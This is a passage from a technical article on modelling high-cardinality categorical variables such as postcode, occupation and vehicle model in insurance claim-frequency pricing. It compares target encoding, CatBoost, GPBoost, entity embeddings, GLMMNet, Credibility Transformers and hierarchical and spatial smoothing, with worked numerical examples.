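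| Policy | Outcome | Earlier claims | Earlier policies | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1/1 = 0.10 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1/2 = 0.05 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.1/3 = 0.367 |
| New customer | unknown | 1 | 3 | 1.1/4 = 0.275 |

The policy with the claim has the lowest code of the three, because its claim affects only the codes of later policies. CatBoost computes codes for new customers from the whole training set. If every policy has its own level, no policy has an earlier one at the same level, so every training code equals the prior. The tree then cannot split on the variable, which is the right result because the variable carries no information.

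The method uses all the data for both the codes and the trees, but it adds noise. The three policies above have the same occupation, yet their codes range from 0.05 to 0.367, and codes for policies early in the order are based on almost no earlier data. CatBoost therefore draws several random orders and switches between them from tree to tree, so that the same policies do not always come first.

### Prediction shift

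Prokhorenkova and colleagues argue that boosting itself has a similar leak. Each new tree fits the errors of the trees before it, but those trees have already used the same policies' outcomes. A training policy's claim has already raised its own prediction, so its remaining error is smaller than it would be for a new policy with the same characteristics and claim. Predictions for training policies therefore follow a different distribution from predictions for new ones, a difference Prokhorenkova and colleagues call prediction shift.

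A proof for a simple case shows that fitting successive trees to the same rows causes bias. The outcome is exactly c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where each x is a yes-or-no variable, and the model consists of two trees with one split each. If the second tree uses fresh data, the average prediction is correct apart from a negligible term. If both trees use the same n rows, the model understates the effect of x₂ by a fraction 1/(n − 1), which is 1% with 101 rows and 0.001% with 100,001. Insurance claims are far noisier and real models have hundreds of trees, so the result doesn't establish how large the bias is for a motor portfolio.

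CatBoost addresses this with ordered boosting, which puts the policies in random order and calculates each policy's error from a model trained only on the policies before it. Training a separate model for every policy would take too long, so CatBoost keeps predictions based on the first 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and uses the same tree structure for all of them. It must use the same random order for the target codes, or a policy's outcome could leak back in through its code. In a speed test, ordered boosting took about 1.7 times as long as the plain version. It reduced log loss most clearly on two datasets with fewer than 40,000 training rows, and on the other seven the two versions were within about 0.6% of each other. For a large personal-lines insurer, the ordered target codes probably matter much more than ordered boosting.

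### Native categorical splits

Some libraries accept the levels directly and look for the best way to divide them into two groups. With k levels there are 2^(k−1) − 1 possible divisions, which is 7 for four occupations and more than 500 million for thirty. A result Walter Fisher published in 1958 allows the software to sort the levels by their average outcome and check only the k − 1 places where it could cut the sorted list.

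LightGBM sorts the levels again at every split, using each level's sum of gradients divided by its sum of second derivatives (the "hessian"). For Poisson claims, the gradients add up to predicted minus actual claims, and the second derivatives are proportional to predicted claims. LightGBM therefore ranks postcodes by actual claims relative to the claims expected from the trees built so far. Ohlsson used the same ratio of actual to expected claims for car models. XGBoost, another boosting library, offers this kind of split as an option. Ranger, an R package for random forests (which average many separately grown trees), sorts the levels once, before growing any trees.

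Sorting categories by outcome amounts to target encoding, and it leaks outcome information in the same way. In the example of 1,000 identical postcodes, a native split can put the 368 without claims on one side, just as a split on the target code did. Re-sorting at each split makes this worse in one respect, because the groups get smaller and their ratios noisier further down the tree, and each split can use the order that best fits its own noise. Ranger sorts only once, but its order still depends on every training policy's own outcome.

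LightGBM has several settings that limit overfitting to categorical variables. By default, it requires at least 100 rows per group of levels, considers at most 32 split points and applies extra penalties to categorical splits. A hundred rows is not much for insurance. A hundred annual policies with a 5% claim frequency produce five claims on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so chance alone often moves the recorded frequency by 40% or more. An insurer would probably have to make these settings stricter and test them on later years. According to LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* page, treating a variable with many levels as numerical often works best, either by using the integer codes as they are or by giving each level a short vector of numbers.

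### GPBoost: random effects alongside the trees

GPBoost keeps the high-cardinality variable out of the trees. Sigrist (2020), in *Gaussian Process Boosting*, starts from the mixed model and replaces its weighted sum of rating variables with boosted trees:

$$y_i = F(x_i) + u_{j[i]} + \varepsilon_i, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2), \quad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

F is the sum of the trees, u_j is the random effect of level j and ε is the remaining noise. At each iteration, the algorithm estimates the two variances with the current trees held fixed, then adds one tree.

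The new tree doesn't fit the ordinary residuals r_i = y_i − F(x_i). With a single categorical variable, the formula in the paper simplifies to fitting values proportional to

$$r_i - Z_j\,\bar{r}_j, \qquad Z_j = \frac{n_j}{n_j + \sigma^2/\sigma_u^2}$$

where n_j is the number of rows in level j and r̄_j is their average residual. Z_j is the credibility weight. Suppose a car model has 20 rows with an average residual of £40, and σ²/σ_u² is 60. Z is then 0.25, and the algorithm subtracts £10 from each residual before it fits the next tree. The trees therefore look for patterns that the shrunken level effects don't already explain.

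Earlier methods, such as mixed-effects random forests, refit the entire forest each time they update the random effects. This is slow, and in Sigrist's experiments it did not converge. GPBoost adds only one tree per update. Boosting can still overfit, which makes the estimate of σ² too small, and therefore Z too large and the shrinkage too weak. A variant of the algorithm estimates the variances on held-out data to avoid this.

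The formulas above assume normal errors. *Latent Gaussian Model Boosting* (Sigrist, 2021) extends the method to other outcomes, including Poisson claim counts. The likelihood is an average over all possible values of the random effects, and for these outcomes that average has no exact formula. The algorithm finds the most plausible values with the same penalised calculation as a GLMM, then uses a normal curve centred on them to approximate the likelihood.

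If postcode enters only as a random effect, it multiplies every price in the postcode by the same factor, so the effect of age cannot differ between postcodes. It can differ if the trees also use coordinates or other postcode data. GPBoost also assumes that level effects are normally distributed. Sigrist cites evidence that moderate departures from this assumption hardly affect accuracy, but a few occupations with three times the usual claim frequency, as in the previous section's example, would be a larger departure.

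### Exposure weights for claim counts

The target-encoding formulas so far count each policy as one, which is wrong when policies last for different lengths of time. Suppose a level has three policies with exposures of 1, 1 and 0.1 years, and only the short one has a claim. The average number of claims per policy is 0.33, which ignores exposure. The average of the three annual frequencies is (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.33, because one claim in a tenth of a year counts as ten a year. The correct raw frequency is total claims divided by total exposure, 1/2.1 = 0.48. With smoothing, the code becomes

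$$\hat{x}_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in j} C_i + a\,p}{\sum_{i \in j} w_i + a}$$

where C is the number of claims, w is the exposure, p is the overall frequency and a is now in policy-years. With p = 0.10 and a = 250, the level's code is 26/252.1 = 0.103. The out-of-fold version takes both sums over the other folds, and the ordered version takes them over earlier policies.

Standard software doesn't necessarily account for exposure when it calculates the codes. The fitting functions of scikit-learn's encoder accept only the categories and outcomes. Unless the user declares the outcome continuous, the encoder also treats whole-number outcomes as class labels, so claim counts of 0, 1 and 2 would give each postcode three codes, one per count. CatBoost's published formula counts rows too, rather than exposure. An insurer may therefore have to calculate the codes itself. It also has to supply each policy's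 exposure to the trees separately, to turn an annual frequency into an expected number of claims.

The insurer can also replace exposure with the expected claims from a model without postcode and set p to 1, as in Ohlsson's method. The code then accounts for the other rating variables.

### Levels that the model has never seen

Insurers regularly have to price new car models, new postcodes and occupations that nobody has declared before. Each method has its own default.

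| Method | Treatment of a new level |
|---|---|
| One-hot columns | Zero in every column, so it goes with "all other levels" at each split |
| Integer codes | Pargent and colleagues give it the code of the most common level |
| Frequency codes | Pargent and colleagues give it a frequency of 1, like the rarest known levels |
| Hashing | The column that its name happens to produce, shared with unrelated levels |
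| Target encoding in scikit-learn | The overall average outcome |
| Mixed-model encoding | The intercept of the mixed model |
| CatBoost | The prior p |
| LightGBM's native splits | A missing value |
| GPBoost | A random effect of zero, so the trees alone set the prediction |

The average is a sensible starting code for a new level, but only if the trees have been trained on policies with little history that have similar codes. CatBoost uses the prior as the code for the first policy of every level in its random order, so the training data contain many policies with little or no history. With naive target encoding, a level with a single policy has an extreme code, and codes close to the average come mostly from large levels with long records, so the trees price a new car model as if it were a well-established average one. Technical variables like those Ohlsson added to his GLM help to price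 new car models with every method.

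## Learned embeddings in neural networks

Target encoding represents each level with a single number. A neural network can instead use a short vector of numbers, called an entity embedding, which is learned along with the rest of the model. Guo and Berkhahn proposed the method in 2016, and Avanzi and colleagues think it is now the most popular way to handle high-cardinality variables in actuarial work on machine learning.

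### From levels to vectors

A basic neural network passes its inputs through several layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed curve to it, such as the hyperbolic tangent. For claim frequency, the last step is

$$\mu = \exp(\beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_m z_m)$$

where the z's are the outputs of the last layer of neurons. This is a GLM with a log link, except that the network constructs the rating variables itself. Richman made this point for insurance in 2021, as Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) recount in *Tab-TRM*.

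The weights start at random values. Gradient descent then processes the policies in small batches, calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

An entity embedding adds a matrix with one column per level. In this invented example, the columns stand for actors, bakers, couriers and dentists:

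$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.6 & 0.7 & -0.6 \\ 0.0 & 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying U by the one-hot vector for a courier, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives the third column, (0.7, 0.8). The network takes these two numbers as inputs, alongside driver age and the other variables. The first number might represent overall risk and the second the extra risk in cities, so actors and couriers would share only one of them. Learned coordinates rarely have such clear meanings. Doubling every entry of U and halving the weights that multiply them would leave every price unchanged.

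Gradient descent adjusts the entries of U together with all the other weights. Levels that affect claims in similar ways tend to get similar columns, whereas one-hot encoding keeps all levels equally far apart.

### Why rare levels cut training short

With 3,000 postcodes and five dimensions, U has 15,000 entries. If the network has six other inputs and three layers of 20, 15 and 10 neurons, the rest of it has only 726 weights. But one-hot encoding the postcodes would require 60,000 weights in the first layer alone.

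Only the policies in a postcode determine its column. If a postcode has 20 policy-years and a claim frequency of 5%, the five numbers in its column depend on about one claim. If the postcode has had no claims, each batch that includes it moves its predicted frequency closer to zero, and no data from other postcodes counteract this. An embedding without further restrictions is therefore a no-pooling method, like one-hot encoding in a GLM.

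The usual protection against overfitting is early stopping. The modeller sets aside part of the training data, often 10% or 20%, and stops training when the loss on that part no longer improves. However, the whole network has to stop at the same time. The columns for rare postcodes may start to fit noise after a few epochs, before the network has learned the effect of driver age. Stopping then leaves the age effect underfitted, but continuing overfits the rare postcodes further.

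In an extreme example from outside insurance, Simchoni and Rosset (2025, *MMbeddings*) trained a network to tell real pairs of Amazon users and highly rated video games from made-up pairs. The data had 200,000 rows, 90,000 users and 20,000 games. With batches of 1,000 rows, the log loss on new data was 0.84 when training stopped after two epochs without improvement, and 2.2 when it stopped after ten. Both are worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair.

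If a level is missing from the training data, its column stays at its random starting values. Setting aside validation data at random can cause this, so Richman and Wüthrich made sure that every level occurred at least once in the training data.

### GLMMNet: one random effect per level

GLMMNet goes back to one number per level and treats it as a random effect:

$$g(\mu_i) = f(x_i) + u_{j[i]}, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma_u^2)$$

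Here g is the link function, usually the logarithm, and f is a neural network that takes every variable except the high-cardinality one. The model extends an earlier one by Simchoni and Rosset, which assumed normally distributed outcomes and so did not suit claim counts or skewed claim sizes.

As with GPBoost, the likelihood has no exact formula for most outcomes. GLMMNet gets round this with variational inference. It assumes that, given the data, each u_j follows a normal distribution with its own mean m_j and standard deviation s_j. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers and the weights of f to minimise a loss with two parts:

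$$\text{Loss} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,\pi(u)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(\text{data} \mid u)\big]$$

π is the prior, N(0, σ_u²), and q is the fitted approximation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. For level j it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m_j^2 + s_j^2}{\sigma_u^2} - 1 - \ln\frac{s_j^2}{\sigma_u^2}\right)$$

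The first part of the loss keeps the level effects close to the prior, and the second favours effects that make the recorded claims likely. The second part gains a term with every policy, so the effects of levels with few policies shrink most, as in a mixed model. The software calculates the second part by drawing random values of u from q at each step.

The two postcodes from the mixed-model example show what an insurer can learn from the fitted numbers. With σ_u at 0.2 and the base frequency held at 0.10, minimising this loss gives:

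| | Small postcode | Large postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Actual claims | 4 | 600 |
| Expected claims | 2 | 500 |
| Mean m | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation s | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Factor on the price | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| 95% interval for the factor | 0.74 to 1.57 | 1.10 to 1.29 |

The large postcode is clearly riskier than average, while the small one could be well above or below average. An embedding provides no such list of postcode effects, because each effect depends on all of the postcode's coordinates and every later layer. The network f is still hard to interpret, although Avanzi and colleagues note that a modeller can replace it with a network built around an ordinary GLM.

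Like GPBoost, GLMMNet adds the level effect only at the last step, so it cannot represent an occupation that is riskier only in cities or a car that is dangerous only with a young driver.

### Embeddings with a penalty for rare levels

Richman and Wüthrich combine the two ideas. Each level has a vector that passes through the whole network, so it can interact with the other variables, and each coordinate of the vector has a normal prior with variance τ². They fit this model either by variational inference or with a simpler penalty, which minimises

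$$\sum_i v_i\left[\,\ell_i + \frac{\lambda}{w_{j[i]}}\,\lVert u_{j[i]}\rVert^2\right]$$

where v_i is the exposure of policy i, ℓ_i is its loss per policy-year, w_j is the total exposure of level j, and ‖u_j‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of its vector. For Poisson claims, λ is 1/(2τ²).

Under the prior, each level has a single penalty of λ‖u_j‖², as in a mixed model. Gradient descent processes the data policy by policy, so dividing by w_j spreads this penalty across the level's policies in proportion to exposure. The penalty coefficient per policy-year is λ/20 in a postcode with 20 policy-years and λ/5,000 in one with 5,000, which makes the penalty 250 times as strong relative to the claims data in the smaller postcode.

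In principle, the value of λ hardly matters, because the network can shrink all the vectors and enlarge the weights that multiply them, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction. The formula therefore controls how much rare levels shrink relative to common ones, but not the overall amount of shrinkage, which σ_u controls in a mixed model. In practice, gradient descent does this rescaling slowly, so Richman and Wüthrich still chose λ by trying several values.

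### A test with vehicle brand, model and detail

They tested the method on 199,971 simulated motor policies with known true claim frequencies. Besides six ordinary variables, each policy had a vehicle brand (20 levels), a model within the brand (100 levels) and a detail within the model (470 levels). The most common detail appeared in 24,171 policies and the rarest in three.

The simulation includes strong interactions. The effect of each detail changes sign with the type of vehicle use, so a detail can raise the frequency by up to 35% for one type of use and lower it by 26% for the other. The effect of each model similarly depends on whether the driver lives in a town.

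Error is measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted Poisson distributions. This equals half the amount by which a model's expected deviance exceeds that of a perfect model. The table gives the results without a penalty, in units of 0.01.

| Categorical variables included | Network with embeddings | GLMMNet | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3947 | 0.3970 | 0.3958 |
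| Brand | 0.2622 | 0.3076 | 0.2763 |
| Model | 0.2188 | 0.2961 | 0.2499 |
| Detail | 0.2615 | 0.3292 | 0.2240 |
| All three | 0.2694 | 0.3305 | 0.2191 |

The network did best with the model variable alone. Brand and detail contain useful information, but adding them made the network worse. With 470 details, training had to stop so early that the network underfitted the other effects. LightGBM didn't have this problem.

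The penalty reduced the network's error with all three categorical variables from 0.2694 to 0.1446. Variational inference gave 0.1410, about a third below the best result without a penalty. The two results are so close that the penalty, the simpler method, seems sufficient. The average error in a policy's predicted frequency was 0.0239 without categorical variables, 0.0177 with all three and no penalty, and 0.0137 with the penalty.

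GLMMNet improved only to 0.2584, mainly because it cannot represent the interactions built into the simulation. The comparison with LightGBM is uneven, since Richman and Wüthrich tuned the penalties for the networks but took LightGBM's settings from an earlier study and didn't try it with shrunken target codes. The simulation also draws each level's effect independently, so it doesn't test whether embeddings can find similar levels. It mostly shows the value of shrinkage and interactions on a single artificial portfolio.

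### Using the vehicle hierarchy

Each vehicle detail belongs to one model and each model to one brand, so Richman and Wüthrich also built each detail's vector by starting with the brand's vector and adding one adjustment for the model and another for the detail. Each adjustment has its own penalty, which keeps the vectors of rare details close to those of their models, and the vectors of rare models close to those of their brands.

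Passing all three vectors to the network brings no benefit over separate embeddings, because the first layer can undo the additions by changing its weights. They therefore tried three alternatives:

- Passing on only the final sum lowered the error from 0.1446 to 0.1351.
- A recurrent layer starts with the brand's vector, combines its output with the model's adjustment, and then combines that output with the detail's adjustment, using the same weights each time. The error was 0.1354.
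- A Transformer layer processes all three at once, and its error was 0.1294, the lowest of any model in the study.

The Transformer relies on a calculation called attention. For each of its inputs, it computes three vectors, known as the query, the key and the value. It then compares the query of one input with the keys of all of them:

$$a_{st} = \frac{\exp(q_s^\top k_t/\sqrt{b})}{\sum_r \exp(q_s^\top k_r/\sqrt{b})}$$

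Here b is the length of the vectors. The weights for each input s add up to one, and the output for s is the weighted average of all the values. The same vehicle detail can therefore contribute differently depending on the vehicle's brand and model.

Plain addition did as well as the recurrent layer, so most of the gain from the hierarchy doesn't require a complicated architecture. Even with the Transformer, the error was still about a third of that of the model without categorical variables.

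### MMbeddings: calculating vectors instead of storing them

The variational version of Richman and Wüthrich's method stores a mean and a variance for each coordinate, which comes to 30,000 numbers for 3,000 postcodes in five dimensions. Simchoni and Rosset replace this table with a second network, the encoder, in four steps:

1. The encoder takes the variables and outcome of each row and produces a mean and a variance for each coordinate.
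2. The software draws a vector from each of these distributions and averages the vectors of rows that share a level.
3. The main network, or decoder, predicts the outcomes from these averages and the other variables.
4. After training, the encoder processes all the training data once more to produce a final vector for each level, which the decoder uses to price new cases.

The loss has the same two parts as in GLMMNet. All levels share the encoder, so the number of parameters no longer depends on the number of levels. It was always 13,651 in the simulations, whereas an ordinary embedding of 100,000 levels in ten dimensions has a million parameters.

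Because the encoder uses outcomes, it risks leakage, as target encoding does. The random draws and the divergence term in the loss limit the leakage. Simchoni and Rosset often found it helpful to hold the final vectors fixed and train the decoder for several more epochs.

Their simulated data had about ten rows per level. The table shows the mean squared error on new data, where noise alone accounts for an error of 1.

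| Levels | Variable left out | Ordinary embedding | Richman and Wüthrich's variational method | MMbeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.29 | 3.67 | 5.25 | 3.46 |
| 1,000 | 4.90 | 3.98 | 4.82 | 3.36 |
| 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.42 | 3.92 | 3.01 |
| 100,000 | 4.93 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 3.10 |

In the simulation, Richman and Wüthrich's method hardly improved on leaving the variable out when there were 100 or 1,000 levels, though it had worked well in their own test. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because their test had nearly 200,000 policies for 590 levels, while the smallest simulated dataset had 1,000 rows. The simulation also draws the true vectors from the normal distribution that MMbeddings assumes, which gives that method an advantage.

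On the Amazon data, MMbeddings had a log loss of 0.64 regardless of how long it was trained, and used 5,400 parameters instead of 1.2 million. Simchoni and Rosset also tested it on five real datasets, covering films, news articles, teaching ratings, songs and cancer patients, with up to 72,000 levels in a variable. The error was about 1% to 8% lower than with ordinary embeddings on four of them, and fell from 0.014 to 0.012 on the songs. These variables have many more levels than those in most actuarial tests, but none of the data come from insurance. The regression loss assumes normal errors, so an insurer would have to adapt it to claim counts and exposure.

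### The Credibility Transformer

Other researchers have focused on the layers after the embeddings. *The Credibility Transformer* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2024) turns every rating variable into a vector of the same length, using an embedding for categorical variables and a small network for numerical ones. Attention then lets the variables interact. For example, the query for a sports car might match the key for a young driver and raise the predicted claim frequency.

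They add one more vector, the CLS token, which initially contains no information about the policy. After attention, it becomes

$$v = P\,v_{\text{CLS}} + (1-P)\,v_{\text{policy}}$$

where v_policy is a weighted average over the policy's rating variables and P is the weight that the token gives to itself. This has the form of the credibility formula, with 1 − P in the place of Z. To make the token represent the portfolio average, training uses its original version, from before attention, in a random 10% of steps. This version is the same for every policy, so the best the network can do with it is to predict the average frequency. After training, it did give 7.35% for everyone, which is the portfolio's average. Actual pricing uses only the version after attention.

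The data were French motor policies, with 610,206 for training and 67,801 for testing. The four categorical variables had 6, 2, 11 and 22 levels. Except for the GLM and the single average, each model below averages the predictions of several networks.

| Model | Test deviance (units of 0.01) | Reduction from the single average |
|---|---|---|
| Single average frequency | 25.445 | 0% |
| GLM | 24.102 | 5.3% |
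| Ordinary network with embeddings | 23.783 | 6.5% |
| Credibility Transformer | 23.711 | 6.8% |
| Deeper version, without the credibility step | 23.607 | 7.2% |
| Deeper version, with the credibility step in 2% of training | 23.577 | 7.3% |

The deeper version has about 320,000 parameters, compared with 1,746 for the basic one. Most of its advantage over the ordinary network comes from the larger architecture, since the credibility step accounts for only about 0.1 percentage points of the reduction. Richman and colleagues tried three frequencies for this step, and all three gave better results than leaving it out, so this small gain is probably real.

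Despite its name, the model doesn't solve the problem of rare levels. Unlike a Bühlmann weight, P is calculated from the policy's characteristics, and its formula has no term for a level's exposure. On the test data, P averaged about 6.5% and never went much above 12.5%. The French data also give little indication of how the model would perform with thousands of postcodes, since they have at most 22 levels per variable and more than 300,000 policy-years.

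### Similar policies as context for new levels

*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) extends the model so that it can use other policies' claims when it prices a policy. For each policy to be priced, the software finds the 64 training policies whose CLS tokens from the first model are most similar. It pools these into a set of up to 1,000 context policies for each batch of 200 policies. Each context policy also receives a vector representing its number of claims, multiplied by v/(v + κ), where v is its exposure and κ is a constant. This factor is Bühlmann's weight applied to a single policy. Attention then combines each new policy's vector with those of the context policies.

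The average of five such networks had a test deviance of 23.676 on the usual split of the French data. With only 46,439 parameters, it beats the basic Credibility Transformer but not the deeper one.

The more relevant test used regions absent from the training data. Padayachy and colleagues held out the 11 smallest of the 22 regions, which made up about 10% of the exposure, as the test set. They relabelled six other small regions in the training data as "unseen" so that the network could learn a vector for new regions, and gave the test regions the same label at prediction time.

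| Model | Test deviance (units of 0.01) |
|---|---|
| Single average frequency | 21.091 |
| Credibility Transformer with the "unseen" label | 20.282 |
| With context policies added | 20.264 |
| After further training of the whole network | 20.259 |

The context reduced the deviance by 0.023, about 0.1%. On the usual split, repeated training runs of the same model typically differed by 0.01 to 0.04, so the reduction could be due to chance. Nearly all of the improvement over the single average came from the other rating variables and the "unseen" label.

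The context policies also came from the training regions, so they contained no claims from the new regions. An insurer launching in a new area could add early local claims to the context without retraining the network. The method may be most useful in that situation, but this experiment didn't test it. The insurer would also have to explain to regulators why a particular set of other customers affected someone's price.

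The "unseen" label is easier to adopt because it works with any embedding. However, the network loses the separate experience of the relabelled regions, which made up about 20% of the training data. Padayachy and colleagues suggest keeping two copies of these records, one with the original label and one with the "unseen" label, as long as neither copy serves as context for the other.

### Tab-TRM: reusing a small network

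Tab-TRM saves parameters by applying the same small networks repeatedly. It starts with an embedding of each rating variable and two further vectors, an answer a and a working state z. One network updates z several times using a, z and all the embeddings, and another then updates a:

$$z \leftarrow z + f_z(a, z, e_1, \dots, e_L), \qquad a \leftarrow a + f_a(a, z)$$

After roughly 16 to 64 updates in total, Tab-TRM calculates the frequency from *a* with a log link and multiplies it by the exposure. Each update makes a small correction, much like a new tree in boosting, but reuses the same parameters instead of adding new ones.

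Padayachy and colleagues report a low Poisson deviance from a very small network, again on the French motor data, whose categorical variables have at most 22 levels. The network saves parameters in the layers after the embeddings, so a variable with 3,000 postcodes would still need a vector for each one. The repeated updates also do not shrink the vectors of postcodes with little exposure.

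## Adding outside knowledge about categories: hierarchies, maps and text

Most of the methods so far pull a rare level towards the average of the whole portfolio, because they use nothing about the level except its claims. An insurer usually knows more, for example that a brewery resembles a distillery more than a bank, or that two postcodes on the same road probably share some of its accidents. A model that includes this information can use claims from similar levels to estimate the effect of a rare one.

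Ohlsson did this when he added engine power and weight to his GLM for car models. The general form is

$$\ln(\mu_i) = \beta_0 + x_i^\top\beta + z_{j[i]}^\top\gamma + u_{j[i]}$$

where x_i holds the ordinary rating variables, z_j holds numbers that describe level j, γ holds coefficients that all levels share, and u_j is a random effect. The outside information sets the value towards which the level shrinks, and u_j lets a level with plenty of claims move away from it. Several of the methods below leave out u_j. The price of a postcode then can't depart from what z_j implies, however many claims the postcode has.

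### Nested random effects for industry codes

Workers' compensation insurance pays for lost wages and medical costs after injuries at work, so an employer's risk depends heavily on its industry. Insurers in the European Union often record the industry with NACE, the EU's classification of economic activities. In the version that Campo and Antonio use, a beer maker has the code 1596, which places it in five increasingly narrow groups: manufacturing; food, drink and tobacco; food and drink; beverages; and beer. Belgium adds a fifth digit, which gives 800 categories at the most detailed level, and an insurer can add a sixth to define its own tariff groups.

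A mixed model can follow this structure with one random effect per level of the hierarchy:

$$\ln(\mu) = \beta_0 + U_j + U_{jk}$$

U_j is the deviation of broad industry j from the average, and U_jk is the deviation of tariff group k from its industry. Each has its own variance.

Suppose claims cost 1% of payroll on average, and the estimate for food manufacturers, after shrinkage, is 1.5%. Breweries, a tariff group within food manufacturing, have a raw rate of 3%, but so little payroll that their own experience gets a weight of 0.1. Without the logarithm, the nested estimate is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 1.5% = 1.65%. A model that ignores the hierarchy shrinks breweries towards 1% instead. If industries differ as much as tariff groups within an industry do, that model gives breweries' own experience a weight of 0.18 and estimates 1.36%. For a food manufacturing tariff group with no data, the nested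 model predicts 1.5% and the model without the hierarchy predicts 1%.

Campo and Antonio (2022), in *Insurance pricing with hierarchically structured data*, discuss three ways to estimate such a model: Jewell's 1975 extension of the credibility formula to hierarchies, Ohlsson's combination of Jewell's method with a GLM, and mixed models.

All three rely on the official hierarchy as a guide to risk, but official schemes sort firms by activity rather than by risk. Dong and Quan (2026), in *InsurTech innovation using natural language processing*, give the example of a brewery that also sells bottles to the public and runs a bar. It could be classed as a manufacturer, a retailer or a restaurant, and its risk estimate would draw on data from a different set of firms in each case. Insurers mostly depend on the owner's description to choose the class.

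Estimation can also fail. Campo and Antonio got negative variance estimates when they fitted a nested model to a Belgian insurer's broad industries and tariff groups.

### Merging industry codes step by step

Their solution is an algorithm called PHiRAT, which merges similar categories from the top of the hierarchy downwards:

1. Fit two mixed models with the broad industry as the only variable, one for claims cost per unit of payroll and one for the number of claims. The two random effects for each industry measure its risk.
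2. Turn each industry's official description into a vector of 300 or 512 numbers, using a text encoder (a neural network that other researchers have already trained on general text). Descriptions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Group the industries with a clustering algorithm that uses both the random effects and the text vectors. Try 10 to 25 clusters with each of three encoders, and keep the grouping with the best score.
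4. Merge neighbouring clusters until each has enough payroll.
5. Within each merged industry, join consecutive tariff groups that have too little payroll. Then repeat the first three steps for the tariff groups, measuring each one's risk relative to its merged industry.
6. Fit the nested model to the new categories.

One of the scores is the silhouette index. For each category it compares a, the average distance to the other members of its cluster, with b, the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster:

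$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average close to 1 means the clusters are compact and far apart. For their main results, Campo and Antonio calculated the scores from the two random effects alone, because the text vectors are long and could otherwise dominate the choice.

The code numbers would be a poor substitute for the text because they place paper and publishing (21 and 22) as close to petroleum and nuclear fuel (23) as to wood products (20).

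Campo and Antonio ran twelve versions, pairing each of three clustering algorithms with each of four scores, on seven years of data and tested them on the eighth. The benchmark merges adjacent codes until each group has enough payroll, because the original categories gave negative variance estimates. A higher Gini index means the predictions better separate high-risk from low-risk companies.

| Grouping | Categories | Gini, training years | Gini, test year | Actual ÷ predicted cost, test year |
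|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent codes merged | 659 | 0.658 | 0.585 | 1.006 |
| PHiRAT, hierarchical clustering with Davies–Bouldin score | 207 | 0.675 | 0.616 | 1.006 |
| PHiRAT, k-medoids with Caliński–Harabasz score | 97 | 0.676 | 0.605 | 1.011 |
| PHiRAT, spectral clustering with silhouette score | 98 | 0.673 | 0.628 | 1.012 |

All twelve versions beat the benchmark in the test year, with Gini indices from 0.596 to 0.628. Their Gini indices also fell less from training to test, so the merged categories overfit less. Most versions predicted the total cost slightly less accurately, and the worst prediction was 1.3% too low.

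The comparison is still a fairly easy test. The benchmark ignores similarity beyond the order of the codes, the pricing model contains no other rating variables, and the data cover only one insurer and one test year. Confidentiality also prevented a comparison with the insurer's own expert grouping, which is the comparison an insurer would most want to see.

The text can override the claims experience when PHiRAT merges categories. Among chemical manufacturers, the makers of fireworks and glue had nearly the same random effects as the basic chemical industry, but PHiRAT merged basic chemicals with pharmaceuticals, whose activity is closer. It also merges tariff groups from different industries only after merging the industries themselves, so it can't correct a bad split at a high level of the official scheme.

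### Folding categories into their parents

*Reducing the dimensionality and granularity in hierarchical categorical variables* (Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens, 2024) uses the hierarchy but no text. The method trains a small neural network with an entity embedding for the most detailed categories, then averages these vectors to get one for each parent category. Working down the hierarchy, it merges categories under the same parent if their vectors are close, and folds a category into its parent if those two vectors are close. PHiRAT can remove a whole level of the hierarchy but can't fold only some of a level's categories into their parents. Both methods produce a list of groups that an actuary can read, unlike the recurrent and Transformer layers that Richman and Wüthrich used for vehicle hierarchies.

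In simulations with 86 detailed categories, only a handful of which truly differed, the method recovered the exact true structure in 90% to 99% of runs with 1,000 observations per category, but in only 43% of runs with 50 to 100. The vectors of rare categories are noisy, and each category counts equally in its parent's average however little data it has. An imperfect grouping can still be useful, since the reduced hierarchy predicted new data better than the full one in 86% of the runs with the least data.

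The test on real data used cancer deaths in 3,047 American counties, not insurance data. The method reduced 51 state-level categories to 8 and lowered the prediction error by about 0.5%, from 0.3357 to 0.3341. The result depends on a threshold for the silhouette index, below which the algorithm merges everything it is comparing. Wilsens and colleagues used 0.7 in the simulations, but on the county data that value collapsed the whole hierarchy and raised the error to 0.3515.

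### Smoothing between neighbouring areas

Postcodes have neighbours as well as parents. Spatial smoothing uses them by changing the penalty in the mixed model. Instead of penalising the distance of each u_j from zero, it penalises differences between areas that share a boundary:

$$\sum_j \left(C_j u_j - E_j e^{u_j}\right) - \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{j\sim l}(u_j-u_l)^2$$

As before, C_j and E_j are actual and expected claims, and the software maximises the expression. The last sum runs over pairs of neighbours, and s reflects how much neighbours typically differ.

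In this invented example, a postcode has four neighbours, each with a long record and a factor of 1.2. Both s and the σ_u of the mixed model are 0.2.

| Expected claims | Actual claims | Factor from the mixed model | Factor with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 400 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

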